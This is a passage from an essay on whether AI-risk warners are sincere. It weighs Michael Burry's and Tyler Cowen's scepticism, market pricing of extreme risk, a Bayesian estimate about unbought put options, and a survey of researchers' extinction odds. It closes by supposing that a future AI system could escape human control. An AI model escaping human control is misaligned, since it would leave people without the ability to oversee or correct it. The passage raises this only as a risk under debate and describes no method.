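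Michael Burry, famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, has considered the warnings and rejects them. *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*, in Tom's Guide, reported that he called the push for a slowdown "self-serving". He thinks it makes the AI companies' products sound powerful and holds back Chinese and open-source competitors. The article noted that this is only an allegation and that Anthropic had been warning about catastrophic risks for years. Burry could be right about the companies' motives even if the danger is real.

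The Economist column in Hindustan Times argued that markets can price the milder harms but not the extreme ones. Fear of hacking had helped push CrowdStrike's shares to nearly 200 times forecast earnings. But economists lack the evidence to calculate the odds of the worst outcomes, and nobody would survive to pay out on a bet. By contrast, the column said, anyone who correctly predicted a supply-chain collapse or financial meltdown could easily make money.

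The lack of reliable odds helps explain why ordinary investors, like insurers that exclude AI, avoid the subject, but it is a weak reason for someone who has publicly given a number not to bet. A person who says the chance of disaster is 10% can work out what a put option is worth to her if she also estimates how many of those disasters would leave markets working. A better reason not to bet is that nobody would be left to pay, though this applies only to the worst outcomes. In a survivable crash, a clearing house guarantees options traded on an exchange, so the buyer doesn't depend on the seller.

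### What the missing puts are evidence of

Cowen treats the failure to buy puts as a sign that the worried aren't serious. The strength of this evidence depends on how many sincere people would buy them. Suppose an observer is 80% sure that a worried person is sincere, and thinks that 5% of sincere people and 1% of insincere ones would own puts. Learning that this person owns none should lower the observer's confidence only to 79%. If the observer instead thinks that half of sincere people would own puts, it should fall to 67%. An estimate of half seems much too high, since most people never trade options, whatever they expect to happen.

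There is better evidence of sincerity. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the leaders of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half put the chance of extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control, at 10% or more. Answering a survey requires no sacrifice, so it doesn't prove that people act on their answers. Coxon, however, gave up a job at Anthropic when the company was about to sell shares to the public.

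Cowen's argument about puts also weakens his argument about prices. If the people who have thought hardest about the danger don't trade, they can affect share prices only by persuading people who do. Other investors can read the warnings and trade on them, so prices could still be accurate. But anyone who cites calm prices as evidence must assume that those investors have weighed the warnings carefully and could profit from acting on them.

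The risk of catastrophe doesn't depend on what anyone owns. If a person doesn't act on her stated odds, that is at most a reason to give those odds less weight, and it doesn't make her technical arguments any weaker. If Hubinger announced that he had bought $10,000 of puts, we would have more reason to think he expects a crash, but hardly any more reason to think that a future AI system would escape human control.
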